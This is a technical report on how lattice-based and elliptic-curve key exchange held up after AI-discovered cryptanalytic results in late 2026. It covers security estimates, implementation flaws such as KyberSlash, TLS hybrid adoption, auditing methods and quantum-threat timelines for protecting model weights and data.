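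Regev showed in 2004 that a fast solution to the dihedral coset problem would also solve certain lattice problems. Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, combined a supposed solution with an improved version of Regev's reduction and concluded that quantum computers could solve LWE in polynomial time. If correct, the result would have applied to LWE with or without extra symmetry, so moving to a more cautious lattice scheme would not have helped. Simon submitted the manuscript on 3 August 2026. The blogger fprox later added "No!" to the title of *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, with a link to a refutation written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

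Experts needed about a week to settle each of the first two cases. An operator who had switched back to elliptic curves on the day of Chen's announcement would have sent a week of traffic with no protection against a later quantum computer, and re-encrypting the data afterward would not protect any copies an attacker had already recorded.

At the CRYPTO 2025 conference, Shi Bai and four colleagues presented an earlier result of this kind, a correct quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for an extended version of the dihedral problem. It works only when the modulus is a power of two, while ML-KEM's modulus is 3,329, and it needs far more samples than the known reductions from LWE can supply.

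### The algorithm of 30 November 2026

Anthropic released four papers on 30 November. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of its model Claude had found the results. Three of the papers support the security of lattice-based encryption. The fourth gives quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for two families of lattices, one of which is module lattices of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. These rings are built from Xⁿ + 1 with n a power of two, and the 2014 exchange, NewHope and ML-KEM all use them. Anthropic also published the proofs in Lean, which confirms that they prove the formal statements of the results. AI models compared those statements with the papers.

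Two weeks earlier Anthropic had shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of cryptographers. The panel published its view on the day of the release, in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). It gives the running time, ignoring smaller factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n)

Here n is the degree (the number of coefficients in each polynomial), k is the rank (the number of polynomials in each lattice point), and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. If k stays fixed while n grows, the running time is n^O(log n), which is quasi-polynomial. But the running time is exponential in poly(k), so the method quickly becomes impractical as k grows.

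The algorithm solves certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of ring-LWE and module-LWE, but it needs a large quantum computer. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on mainstream schemes that use lattices without extra symmetry.

CIRG also estimated how many operations the attack would take on ML-KEM-512, the smallest version of the standard. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and made assumptions that favour the attacker. Even so, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, while the best earlier attacks take about 2^118 operations by the Core-SVP count. CIRG calls the attack's scale "galactic", a computer science term for algorithms that beat others only on inputs too large to matter in practice.

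An algorithm can be much faster in theory and much slower in use because of a multiplier hidden in its exponent. For n = 256, n^(log₂ n) is 2^64, because log₂ 256 is 8 and 8 × 8 is 64. If the algorithm takes more than 2^1000 operations, the hidden multiplier must therefore be at least about 16. The table uses a multiplier of 16 and compares the result with the designers' rule that a general search for the shortest vector in n dimensions takes about 2^(0.29n) operations. It illustrates how the two grow with n and doesn't estimate the number of operations needed to attack any real scheme.

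| Degree n | General search | Quasi-polynomial method, multiplier 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^74 | 2^1024 |
| 1,024 | 2^297 | 2^1600 |
| 4,096 | 2^1188 | 2^2304 |
| 16,384 | 2^4751 | 2^3136 |
| 65,536 | 2^19005 | 2^4096 |

With this multiplier, the new method outperforms the old one only at a degree of about 10,000, where neither is feasible. If later work brought the multiplier down to 2, the figure for n = 1,024 would be 2^200, and developers would have to take the attack seriously. CIRG expects improvements soon but leaves open whether they will make any practical scheme easier to break.

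### What happens to the worst-case theorem

The 2010 theorem for ring-LWE is still true. It assumes that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm can find fairly short vectors in every ideal lattice of the ring. The new algorithm does not refute this assumption, because its running time of n^(log n) eventually exceeds every polynomial. But an ideal lattice is a module lattice of rank 1, the case that suits the algorithm best. Cryptographers had believed that the problem takes exponential time on a quantum computer at the approximation factors that matter for encryption. This is wrong for the problems the algorithm covers, which it solves in far less time.

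The theorem also implies that the worst-case problem on ideal lattices can be solved in quasi-polynomial time wherever the new algorithm solves a version of ring-LWE that meets the theorem's conditions on modulus and errors. Chen had used Regev's theorem in the same way.

The difference between polynomial and quasi-polynomial running times appears only in how security grows with n. At the single size n = 1,024, n^(log₂ n) equals n^10. Against an exponential attack, doubling n roughly doubles the bits of security. Against a quasi-polynomial attack with a fixed multiplier, doubling the bits from n = 1,024 requires raising n to about 18,000. Even a perfectly tight version of the theorem could now guarantee only this slower growth, at least for the covered problems.

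Other theorems rely on stronger assumptions, so the new algorithm removes more of their guarantees. The ring-based result of Stehlé and colleagues assumes that the lattice problem takes exponential time even on a quantum computer. That assumption is false where the new algorithm applies, so the theorem guarantees nothing in those cases.

The ring-LWE theorem relies on the hardness of a lattice problem that now has a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm. For a developer with a real connection, this takes away little numerical assurance, because the theorem was already far too loose to guarantee security at n = 1,024. But it weakens the theorem as a guide to which problems are worth building on, a use Peikert had defended. Regev's theorem for plain LWE doesn't have this difficulty, because it starts from lattices without extra symmetry.

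### Why the 2014 exchange and ML-KEM are affected differently

A ring-LWE scheme's secret is a single polynomial, so the natural way to strengthen the scheme is to raise n. In this ring n must be a power of two, so the next size up from the 2014 exchange is 2,048. The lattice an eavesdropper would build from the exchange consists of triples of polynomials and has rank 3 however large n becomes. The new algorithm gains most over older attacks when n grows and the rank stays fixed.

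ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and reaches its higher security levels by raising k from 2 to 3 and then 4. The quasi-polynomial result describes how the new attack scales as n grows, so by itself it doesn't describe how the attack scales from one ML-KEM level to the next. The work the attack requires rises steeply with k. Even if poly(k) were simply k, going from k = 2 to k = 4 would double the exponent and so square the work.

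After reading the paper, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson updated his blog post to say that the effect on encryption might strongly depend on whether anyone can improve the algorithm's dependence on rank. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the update, in which Aaronson also recommends a commentary by Peikert as "very helpful". A better dependence on rank is therefore the development to watch for ML-KEM, while a smaller multiplier would be enough for the 2014 exchange, whose rank is already small.

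No attack published so far makes it feasible to break the 2014 exchange either. CIRG's estimate covers only ML-KEM-512 and the smallest version of ML-DSA, a signature standard on the same kind of lattice. But Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits says in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that degrees of 256, 512 and 1,024 are much smaller than the attack requires. The 2014 exchange uses degree 1,024.

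### How cryptographers read the result

Commentators agree that traffic recorded under ML-KEM is no easier to read today than it was in October. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems", and an MIT cryptographer as saying that the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth". The attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy, according to the summary of Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (1 December 2026).

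Views differ on the long-term security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic told Reuters that the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in both standards. Aaronson went further in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), written before the paper was out, saying that ring-LWE and module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard". *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) described the mathematics behind the two standards as only slightly weaker. Aaronson and Otto use different measures. Aaronson is correct in the theoretical sense of hardness, which concerns how an attack's running time grows with problem size, but the published algorithm does not weaken the standards at the key sizes in use. Aaronson agreed that there was no imminent danger, but warned that constants "can be and very often are improved".

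Three days after the release, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It asked organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption and called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections urgently, given how capable AI has become as an analytic tool. On the same day, Cloudflare (2026) brought its deadline for completing the move to post-quantum encryption forward from 2029 to 2027.

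Ryan and CIRG give operators different advice. Ryan advises those who already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a hasty change of keys or ciphers is more likely to expose data than the new algorithm is. They can switch later if standards bodies withdraw the current versions. CIRG also wants the transition to continue, but recommends that adopters choose the highest security level each application can support, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and design systems so that one scheme can quickly replace another.

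Ryan's advice suits signatures, since a new signature scheme protects every connection made after the change, but it suits recorded traffic less well. If someone makes the attack practical in 2035, an operator who changed schemes in 2034 will still have ten years of recorded traffic protected by the old one. CIRG's first recommendation, ML-KEM-1024, addresses this while adding very little overhead to each connection, and its higher rank makes both the old and the new attacks harder.

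Most TLS connections that use ML-KEM already combine it with an elliptic curve, which Aaronson gives as one reason not to panic. The elliptic curve protects against an attacker with an ordinary computer who finds a flaw in ML-KEM. It adds no protection against this attack, because anyone with a quantum computer large enough to run it could first break the curve with Shor's algorithm. To protect recorded traffic against further progress in attacking module lattices, the scheme combined with ML-KEM must also resist quantum computers and must not use the same kind of lattice.

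### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and classical attacks

The attacks described so far all need a quantum computer. Two other results from autumn 2026 do not, so they would be more dangerous if they could be made practical.

The first depends on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Other researchers have since used the refutation to build attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. CIRG describes these attacks as slightly subexponential, meaning that the exponent in their running time grows a little more slowly than the lattice's dimension.

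Theorists had also used the hypothesis to prove that finding the exact nearest lattice point takes exponential time. Those proofs can no longer rely on it, which removes one reason for believing that lattice problems are hard in general. They were never direct evidence that lattice-based encryption is secure, however, because they covered exact solutions or very small approximation factors, and an attack on LWE needs only a much rougher answer.

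The second result concerns lattices without extra symmetry. In *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, Honggang Hu (2026) proved on 29 September, before the refutation, that an ordinary computer can distinguish plain LWE with n unknowns from random data in time and memory 2^Θ(n/ln ln n), where Θ hides a constant factor in the exponent. The algorithm needs only slightly more equations than unknowns, which matters because an eavesdropper can't ask for more equations. The theorem covers errors of fixed size, like those in practical schemes, when the modulus is a prime that grows like a power of n with an exponent above one half.

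The double logarithm grows so slowly that the gain is hard to notice. For n = 1,344, the largest dimension in FrodoKEM, ln ln n is just under 2, and it reaches 3 only when n is over 500 million. The saving at real key sizes therefore depends almost entirely on the hidden constant. Hu says that the analysis doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM, whose equations depend on one another through the module structure. The analysis doesn't cover FrodoKEM either, because FrodoKEM's moduli are powers of two, but an auditor shouldn't count on this technical gap lasting.

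### HAWK

In July 2026 an AI model broke HAWK, a lattice-based candidate in NIST's competition for additional signature standards, at its real key sizes, which the November algorithm does not do. HAWK's security depends on the lattice isomorphism problem. Its public key describes the simplest lattice, the grid of all whole-number points, after a secret rotation in many dimensions. Only someone who knows the rotation can sign. To keep the keys small, HAWK's designers made the lattice a rank-2 module over a cyclotomic ring.

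Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a better way to recover the signing key of HAWK, a signature scheme that had been through two years of expert review. By Anthropic's account, the model worked with one researcher for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, and effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Anthropic released code to verify the attack, and HAWK's designers voluntarily withdrew the scheme, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026). The same model improved the best attack on a version of AES reduced to seven rounds, whereas full AES has at least ten. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes neither finding threatens encryption in use.

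The attack on HAWK doesn't carry over to LWE, which is a different problem, and no weights ever depended on HAWK for their secrecy. But it weakens a common argument for ML-KEM, that people have tried for years to break such schemes and failed. In 2020, two years of review without a break would have been modest evidence that a new scheme was secure. If a model can find in 60 hours what reviewers missed in two years, then years of survival before 2026 are weaker evidence than they used to be, and hours of failed machine search become some evidence of security.

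Failed attacks are useful as evidence only if somebody publishes them. CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. It already treats Anthropic's lack of success against unstructured lattices as "meaningful evidence" for their security. But without a figure for the effort, outsiders can't tell whether the search was thorough or brief.

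### Unstructured lattices and Frodo

Most of the recent adverse results concern lattices with extra symmetry. The new quantum algorithm exploits the ring, the attacks that followed OpenAI's refutation apply to structured lattices, and HAWK was a module scheme. Earlier quantum algorithms for ideal lattices, which achieve only very large approximation factors, depended on the same symmetry. For lattices without it, the sound results are Hu's, which gives a very small asymptotic gain, and the positive findings in Anthropic's other papers, which CIRG says strengthen the theoretical foundation of this kind of encryption.

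The running-time formula also shows why the November attack does not extend to unstructured lattices. Their polynomials have a single coefficient each, so all of their size comes from k rather than n, and the algorithm scales badly in k.

Frodo is a key exchange built on plain LWE. Its designers dropped the ring structure because they suspected that it might one day help an attacker. Aaronson asks why standards bodies did not choose this route from the start and accept the larger keys: "why dance on the ledge?" The usual objection is the size of those keys, which the ring structure would make more compact. In FrodoKEM, each side multiplies a large public matrix by eight secret columns and sends the result. The two sides then hold 8-by-8 tables of nearly equal numbers, and each entry provides two to four bits of the key.

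In the largest version, the server's message contains 1,344 × 8 two-byte numbers, or about 21.5 kilobytes, and the two messages total about 43 kilobytes. The corresponding ML-KEM messages total about 3 kilobytes. In the designers' 2016 tests, an early version needed about 1.3 milliseconds of computation on each side and sent 4.7 times as much data as NewHope.

A website that serves small pages to millions of visitors has good reason to avoid this overhead. For a developer who copies weights between data centres, 43 kilobytes is about one part in five million of a 225-gigabyte file, and even a new key exchange for every gigabyte would add less than one part in 20,000. The overhead matters more for user requests, whose text may be only 10 to 100 kilobytes. A developer could keep ML-KEM for those and add FrodoKEM to the bulk transfers, where a recording of the traffic contains the whole model.

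Combining FrodoKEM with ML-KEM would protect a recording from any attack that depends on the ring. But a general algorithm for LWE, of the kind that Chen and Simon mistakenly announced, would break both schemes. A scheme that doesn't use lattices, such as one based on error-correcting codes, would protect against such an algorithm. CIRG recommends that NIST and other bodies standardise more systems of diverse design, even if they are less efficient.

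## What can be checked in software and on live connections

A program can leak the key even if no published attack breaks the lattice problem it relies on. It may compute a wrong value, or take slightly longer for some secrets than for others. The lattice-based exchange may also never run, because the machine at the other end supports only elliptic curves. Engineers can check for all three problems, and the tools for the first two include machine-checked proof.

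### Machine-checked proofs of ML-KEM

Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2024), in *Formally verifying Kyber Episode V*, used EasyCrypt, a proof checker for cryptographic arguments, to build one chain from the lattice assumption to running code:

1. ML-KEM's underlying encryption scheme hides messages if a variant of module-LWE is hard, and honest decryptions rarely fail.
2. The re-encryption check turns that scheme into one that withstands malformed ciphertexts.
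3. ML-KEM, as NIST was then specifying it, has both properties.
4. Two programs compute exactly what the specification prescribes, and their running time does not depend on the secrets.

The programs are in Jasmin, a language close to assembly whose compiler has a machine-checked proof of its own.

The chain assumes that module-LWE is hard. It also models the hash functions as random functions that the attacker queries on an ordinary computer, so it doesn't cover an attacker who queries them on a quantum computer. The programs receive their random bytes from outside, so the proof can't rule out a generator that produces the same bytes twice. The chain also doesn't cover TLS, including its certificates and tickets.

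Most servers run other code, and the proofs for that code cover less.

| Code | Tools | What the proofs cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasmin programs of Almeida and colleagues | EasyCrypt | The security argument, correct results, timing | Quantum access to the hash functions, random numbers |
| libcrux, in Rust, from the company Cryspen | hax, F* | Correct arithmetic, no crashes, no branching on secrets | The security argument, the translation from Rust, the models of processor instructions |
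| mlkem-native, in C and assembly, from the Linux Foundation's PQ Code Package | CBMC, HOL Light | No memory errors in the C code, correct results from assembly routines | Whether the C code computes the right results |

The models of processor instructions have already missed a fault. Libcrux speeds up its hashing with an instruction that some Arm processors lack, and on those it used a substitute routine outside the verified code. The routine produced incorrect hashes, and therefore incorrect keys, until Cryspen corrected it in late 2025. The proofs were still valid for the code they described. A fault like this usually makes the connection fail, because a machine that hashes incorrectly can't agree on a key with one that hashes correctly. A developer who runs the same faulty build at both ends would not see that failure.

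### Timing leaks

Faults that leave the output correct are harder to notice. At the end of ML-KEM decryption, the receiver rounds each of 256 numbers between 0 and 3,328 to a bit. Kyber's reference code did this by doubling the number, adding 1,664, dividing by 3,329 and keeping the last bit of the whole-number result. For example, 100 gives 1,864 / 3,329, which rounds down to 0, and 1,700 gives 5,064 / 3,329, which rounds down to 1.

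On some processors, division takes longer when the number being divided is larger. The numbers divided here depend on the private key and the ciphertext, so a sender who chooses ciphertexts and times the replies learns something about the key. *KyberSlash*, by Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, demonstrated the leak on a Raspberry Pi 2 and a common Arm microcontroller. The leak in the step that compresses the re-encrypted ciphertext revealed the private key within minutes, and the leak in the rounding step revealed it in a few hours.

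The corrected code avoids division. It doubles the number, adds 1,665, multiplies by 80,635 and discards the last 28 binary digits, which is the same as dividing by 2^28 and rounding down. For 1,700, the multiplication is 5,065 × 80,635 = 408,416,275, and discarding the digits leaves 1, as before. Multiplication takes the same time for all inputs on nearly every processor.

Many builds for large servers avoided the problem by accident, because compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a multiplication. Compilers can also introduce a leak. The reference code used a mask to turn each message bit into 0 or 1,665 without making any decision that depends on the bit. In 2024 Antoon Purnal of PQShield found that some versions and settings of the Clang compiler replaced the mask with a conditional jump. He recovered an ML-KEM-512 private key in under ten minutes by timing the resulting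 program on an Intel processor. A review of the source code alone would have missed this leak. A proof about Jasmin code covers this case, because the Jasmin compiler's own proof includes timing.

Both attacks need many decryptions under one key. In TLS 1.3 the client creates the ML-KEM key pair and decrypts with it once per connection, so a client that makes a new pair for every connection gives an attacker only one measurement per key. The risk is mainly to software that reuses a key to save time.

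NIST runs a validation programme in which a laboratory feeds test inputs to an implementation and compares the outputs with the correct ones. An auditor can look up a product's certificate, which is good evidence against errors like the one in libcrux if the laboratory tested the type of processor the product runs on. The certificate gives no evidence that the code is free of timing leaks, because code with the KyberSlash flaw passes every such test.

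### How the hybrid combines two secrets

The usual lattice-based option in TLS today is X25519MLKEM768, which runs ML-KEM-768 alongside X25519, a key exchange on a 256-bit elliptic curve. The client sends a 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key followed by a 32-byte X25519 share. The server replies with a 1,088-byte ML-KEM ciphertext and its own 32-byte share. Together these total 2,336 bytes, compared with 64 for X25519 alone.

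Each machine now has two 32-byte secrets. It joins them, with ML-KEM's first, and feeds the 64 bytes into the hash-based function that previously received only the elliptic-curve secret. Everything after that in TLS 1.3 is unchanged. The order follows US federal rules, which expect the secret from an approved method to come first.

If an attacker recovers the whole X25519 secret, the other 32 bytes are still unknown, and without them the function's output looks random. The same holds if the attacker recovers the other secret but not the X25519 one. *Hybrid Key Encapsulation Mechanisms and Authenticated Key Exchange* (Bindel, Brendel and colleagues, 2019) proves results of this type, in which the combined key is secure if either component is. The proof needs the combining function to behave like a random function whichever of its two inputs is secret. Cryptographers believe the function in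 TLS does this, but they have not derived it from a simpler assumption. Both secrets also have fixed lengths, so no two different pairs can produce the same 64 bytes.

TLS also hashes both opening messages into the keys. If an attacker replaces one of the key shares in transit, the two machines derive different keys and the connection fails.

### What an observer can read

Each key exchange method has a public number, and X25519MLKEM768 is 4588. The client lists the numbers it supports in the ClientHello, and the ServerHello contains the number the server chose. Anyone with a copy of the two messages can therefore tell:

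- whether the connection used the hybrid or fell back to X25519 alone
- whether it was a resumed session without a fresh key exchange, in which case the ServerHello contains no key share
- whether either machine reused a key share, by comparing the bytes with those of other connections

TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, so a passive observer can't see what kind of signature the server used, but a tester who connects to the server can. Nobody outside can see how the machines generated their random numbers or whether they erased the secrets afterward.

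A tester can learn more by making two connections to a server than by watching its traffic. Using a recent version of OpenSSL, the tester first offers only the hybrid key exchange. If the connection succeeds, the server supports it. The tester then offers only X25519. If that also succeeds, the server still accepts clients with old software, and their data travels without lattice protection. A public website has to accept old clients, but the operator of a link between two data centres controls both ends and can configure them to refuse everything except the hybrid. A transfer involving an outdated machine then fails instead of going ahead without lattice protection.

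### Adoption, and the traffic it leaves out

Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large share of websites, reported in October 2025 that more than half of human requests through its network used post-quantum key exchange. Browsers account for most of the growth in its use. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's systems offer the hybrid by default, so a site gains it as soon as its server or relay supports it. Since September 2026, site owners on the network have been able to see the figure for their own site in its traffic statistics and logs, according to the summary of Cloudflare's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026).

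The October figure covers people using browsers. It leaves out automated traffic and the second leg of each request, from Cloudflare to the site's own server. Model weights are copied between two programs, so whether the transfer uses the hybrid depends on the library in each program. OpenSSL has offered the hybrid by default only since version 3.5, released in April 2025. Ubuntu 24.04, a version of Linux that many servers run, came with OpenSSL 3.0, which has no ML-KEM. A copying tool built on that library uses an elliptic-curve key exchange even when the storage service at the other end supports the hybrid.

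SSH is ahead of TLS in adopting post-quantum key exchange. OpenSSH, the most common SSH implementation, has used a post-quantum hybrid by default since 2022, and in 2025 it changed that default to ML-KEM with X25519. An engineer who copies a checkpoint over an up-to-date SSH connection gets lattice protection without configuring it.

Other traffic uses neither protocol. Inside a training cluster, weights usually travel by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card writes straight into another machine's memory. RDMA has no built-in encryption, so operators who want it have to add it in the network cards or switches.

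Many operators encrypt the whole line between data centres with MACsec, which works below the level of individual connections. MACsec commonly starts from a symmetric key that the operator installs at both ends, so there is no elliptic-curve share for a quantum computer to attack. However, this setup lacks forward secrecy. The devices send each new traffic key encrypted under a key derived from the installed one, so anyone who records the traffic and later steals the installed key can recover the traffic keys and decrypt the recording. A lattice-based key exchange would remove this weakness, which cannot be detected by counting TLS connections.

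Internal traffic can move to lattice-based key exchange early. In November 2022, Google announced that it had added a lattice scheme, in a hybrid with X25519, to the protocol that protects communication between its own services. Outsiders know this from Google's announcement because they cannot test those connections.

### The warnings of December 2026

The elliptic curve used to be the conservative half of the hybrid key exchange, but in the first days of December 2026 specialists began to worry more about it than about the lattice half.

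On 2 December the US National Security Agency told the owners and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. NSA (2026) gave a reason besides quantum computers: leading AI companies had told the government about findings that affect some of the cryptography in use now. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the agencies within hours. Their two-sentence position, in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, does not mention a weakness.

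The agencies did not name the affected systems, so readers looked for clues in the technical advisory. It tells operators to record which algorithms they use and to look especially for any outside the NSA's approved lists. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes the advisory's examples, which include the signature scheme EdDSA and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. The curves to look for include X25519 and P-256, which protect most web traffic.

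Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit curves "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", that RSA and P-384 might still serve as a stopgap, and that ML-KEM and ML-DSA were sound. Valsorda also thought the new attack ran on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without a matching advance in quantum computers, and the agencies mentioned none (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The security consultancy Latacora (2026), in *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026*, agreed that an advance against the common curves was the probable explanation.

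Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure of that reading. The agency had already recommended P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits before this advisory, so the list might have looked the same even if nobody had found a new attack. Garrett similarly says that the NSA usually recommends one algorithm from each family and leaves out others without considering them insecure. Hurst's objection is a good one if we consider only the advisory's wording.

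The arithmetic of elliptic curves fits Valsorda's reading. The best published method for breaking a curve with an ordinary computer takes about the square root of the number of points on the curve, which is 2^128 steps for a 256-bit curve and 2^192 for P-384. If a new method cut the exponent by a third, P-256 and X25519 would drop to about 2^85 steps, close to what a very rich attacker could manage, and P-384 would drop to 2^128. An agency that knew of such a method would want to retire the smaller curves and could tolerate the larger one for a while. The cut of a third is only an illustration, because nobody outside a small group knows the real figure.

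### What Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a statement disclosing that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, not in code that a software update could fix. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers of 30 November. On 2 December, Matishak and Martin had been unable to tell whether the agencies were referring to those papers.

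The statement confirms that there is a new finding, a question Hurst had left open, but doesn't identify the algorithm. The recommended move to post-quantum standards would replace RSA, older forms of Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves but leave AES and the hash functions unchanged, so the weakness is presumably in one of the three it would replace. According to the post that Tsai reproduces, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was briefed on the discovery and advised people to assume that it covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

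Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and exact discovery dates, have restricted access to the findings, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop such attacks. This protects live systems while operators migrate, but it also prevents outside cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are. Developers therefore have to base their decisions on statements from two companies and several governments. According to a report in Tsai's collection, UK officials have also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and likewise see no immediate threat.

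For recorded traffic, "no immediate threat" is a weak reassurance. Migrating in 2027 doesn't protect traffic that an attacker recorded under X25519 in 2024. Until this month, the attacker needed a large quantum computer to read it. If the weakness is in X25519 and works on ordinary computers, the attacker needs only the method and enough processors. The companies note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

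If a connection made today uses X25519 alone, its contents may be readable far sooner than planned. If it uses the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM, ML-KEM still protects the contents, but X25519 is no longer a reliable partner, so a flaw in ML-KEM that ordinary computers can exploit would expose them. An operator who wants a stronger partner can use SecP384r1MLKEM1024, which pairs P-384 with the largest version of ML-KEM. This also follows the Cryptography Incident Review Group's advice to use the highest security level available. The two messages total 3,330 bytes, about a kilobyte more than the usual hybrid.

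Signatures also become urgent. The argument for postponing their replacement was that forging one takes a quantum computer at the moment of connection. An attack that breaks P-256, a curve many servers sign with, on ordinary computers would remove that obstacle. Valsorda therefore thinks post-quantum authentication has gone from "a later thing to a now thing", while still putting key exchange first.

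### What AI developers have disclosed

The statement of 5 December contains the most specific commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI are bringing forward the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027, and critical systems will finish earlier. That is about three years ahead of the federal deadline for key exchange on the most important government systems, which Matishak and Martin give as 2030.

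It also shows that the migration is unfinished. The companies don't give the share of their traffic that already uses ML-KEM, define "critical systems" or mention model weights. The statement would be true if only signatures remained to be migrated, or if much of the internal traffic still depended on elliptic curves. In the second case, someone who recorded that traffic could decrypt it later with a large enough quantum computer.

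Developers' promises to customers are older and less precise. In 2025 OpenAI promised on its enterprise privacy page that it encrypted data in transit with TLS 1.2 or later. The hybrid key exchange exists only in TLS 1.3, so a company could keep that promise without using a lattice. The promise also covers customers' data, not the company's own model weights.

An outside auditor could replace many of these promises with evidence, given enough access.

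| Question | What the auditor needs | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does the public service support the hybrid? | An internet connection | What happens behind the first server |
| Does a private link use it? | The opening messages of each connection, from the operator or a tap | Transfers that take another route |
| Do machines reuse key shares or resume old sessions? | The same messages, over days or weeks | Secrets kept in memory after use |
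| Which library runs, and does it match the verified code? | The installed program and a build that others can reproduce | Faults outside the proof, such as the random number generator |
| Is traffic inside the cluster encrypted? | The settings of network cards and switches | Whether the settings stay in force after the visit |
| Did the machines erase their secrets? | The running systems | Copies in backups and crash reports |

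Checking a sample of connections is a poor method for weights, because each connection may carry a complete model. Suppose 1 per cent of transfers fall back to X25519. An auditor who examines 50 random connections has a 61 per cent chance of seeing none that fell back, while an eavesdropper who records 100 transfers has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one. Logging the number of the key exchange method takes only a couple of bytes per connection, so the operator can record it for every transfer and give the auditor the full log. The auditor can then compare the log with traffic captured by a tap on the line.

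## Quantum computers and how long weights and data must stay secret

If a checkpoint was sent over a network in 2024 with X25519 as the only key exchange, anyone who recorded the transfer may one day be able to decrypt it. The harm to the developer depends on when that happens. If the recording becomes readable in 2040 and the model was obsolete by 2027, the developer has lost little.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality between three lengths of time. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* defines them as follows:

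- **x, the shelf-life:** how many years the data must stay secret
- **y, the migration time:** how many years the organisation needs to replace its encryption
- **z, the threat time:** how many years remain until a quantum computer can break the old encryption

Data is at risk if x + y > z.

The migration time counts because the organisation keeps sending files under the old encryption until it finishes. Suppose migration takes three years, each file needs five years of secrecy, and a quantum computer arrives in seven years. Files sent in the third year are exposed, because they must stay secret into the eighth year. Migrating faster doesn't protect traffic that an eavesdropper has already recorded. A file sent in 2024 that needs ten years of secrecy must stay secret until 2034, whatever the organisation does now.

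The threat time z depends on which key exchange the connection used. For a hybrid with ML-KEM, z is the time until someone can break the lattice problem as well, and the quantum algorithm of 30 November would need more than 2^1000 operations for even the smallest version of ML-KEM. For X25519 alone, z could be close to zero even without a quantum computer if the weakness that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December turns out to cover elliptic curves. The quantum forecasts are therefore an upper limit on how long older recordings protected only by X25519 will stay unreadable.

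### The machine that could break a key exchange

Physical qubits make an error about once in a thousand operations, which is far too often for Shor's algorithm. Designers therefore combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit that rarely fails. They measure the length of the calculation mainly in Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that take a lot of resources to do without errors.

*Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) reports that the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated 20 million. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, reduced this to under a million with the same assumptions about the hardware. Most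 of the saving came from approximate arithmetic, which cut the logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,399 but lengthened the calculation to about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, spread over nine runs on average. Longer RSA keys add little protection. Moving to a 3,072-bit key, the size the NSA has recommended, roughly triples the number of gates Gidney's method needs and increases the number of qubits by less than 50%.

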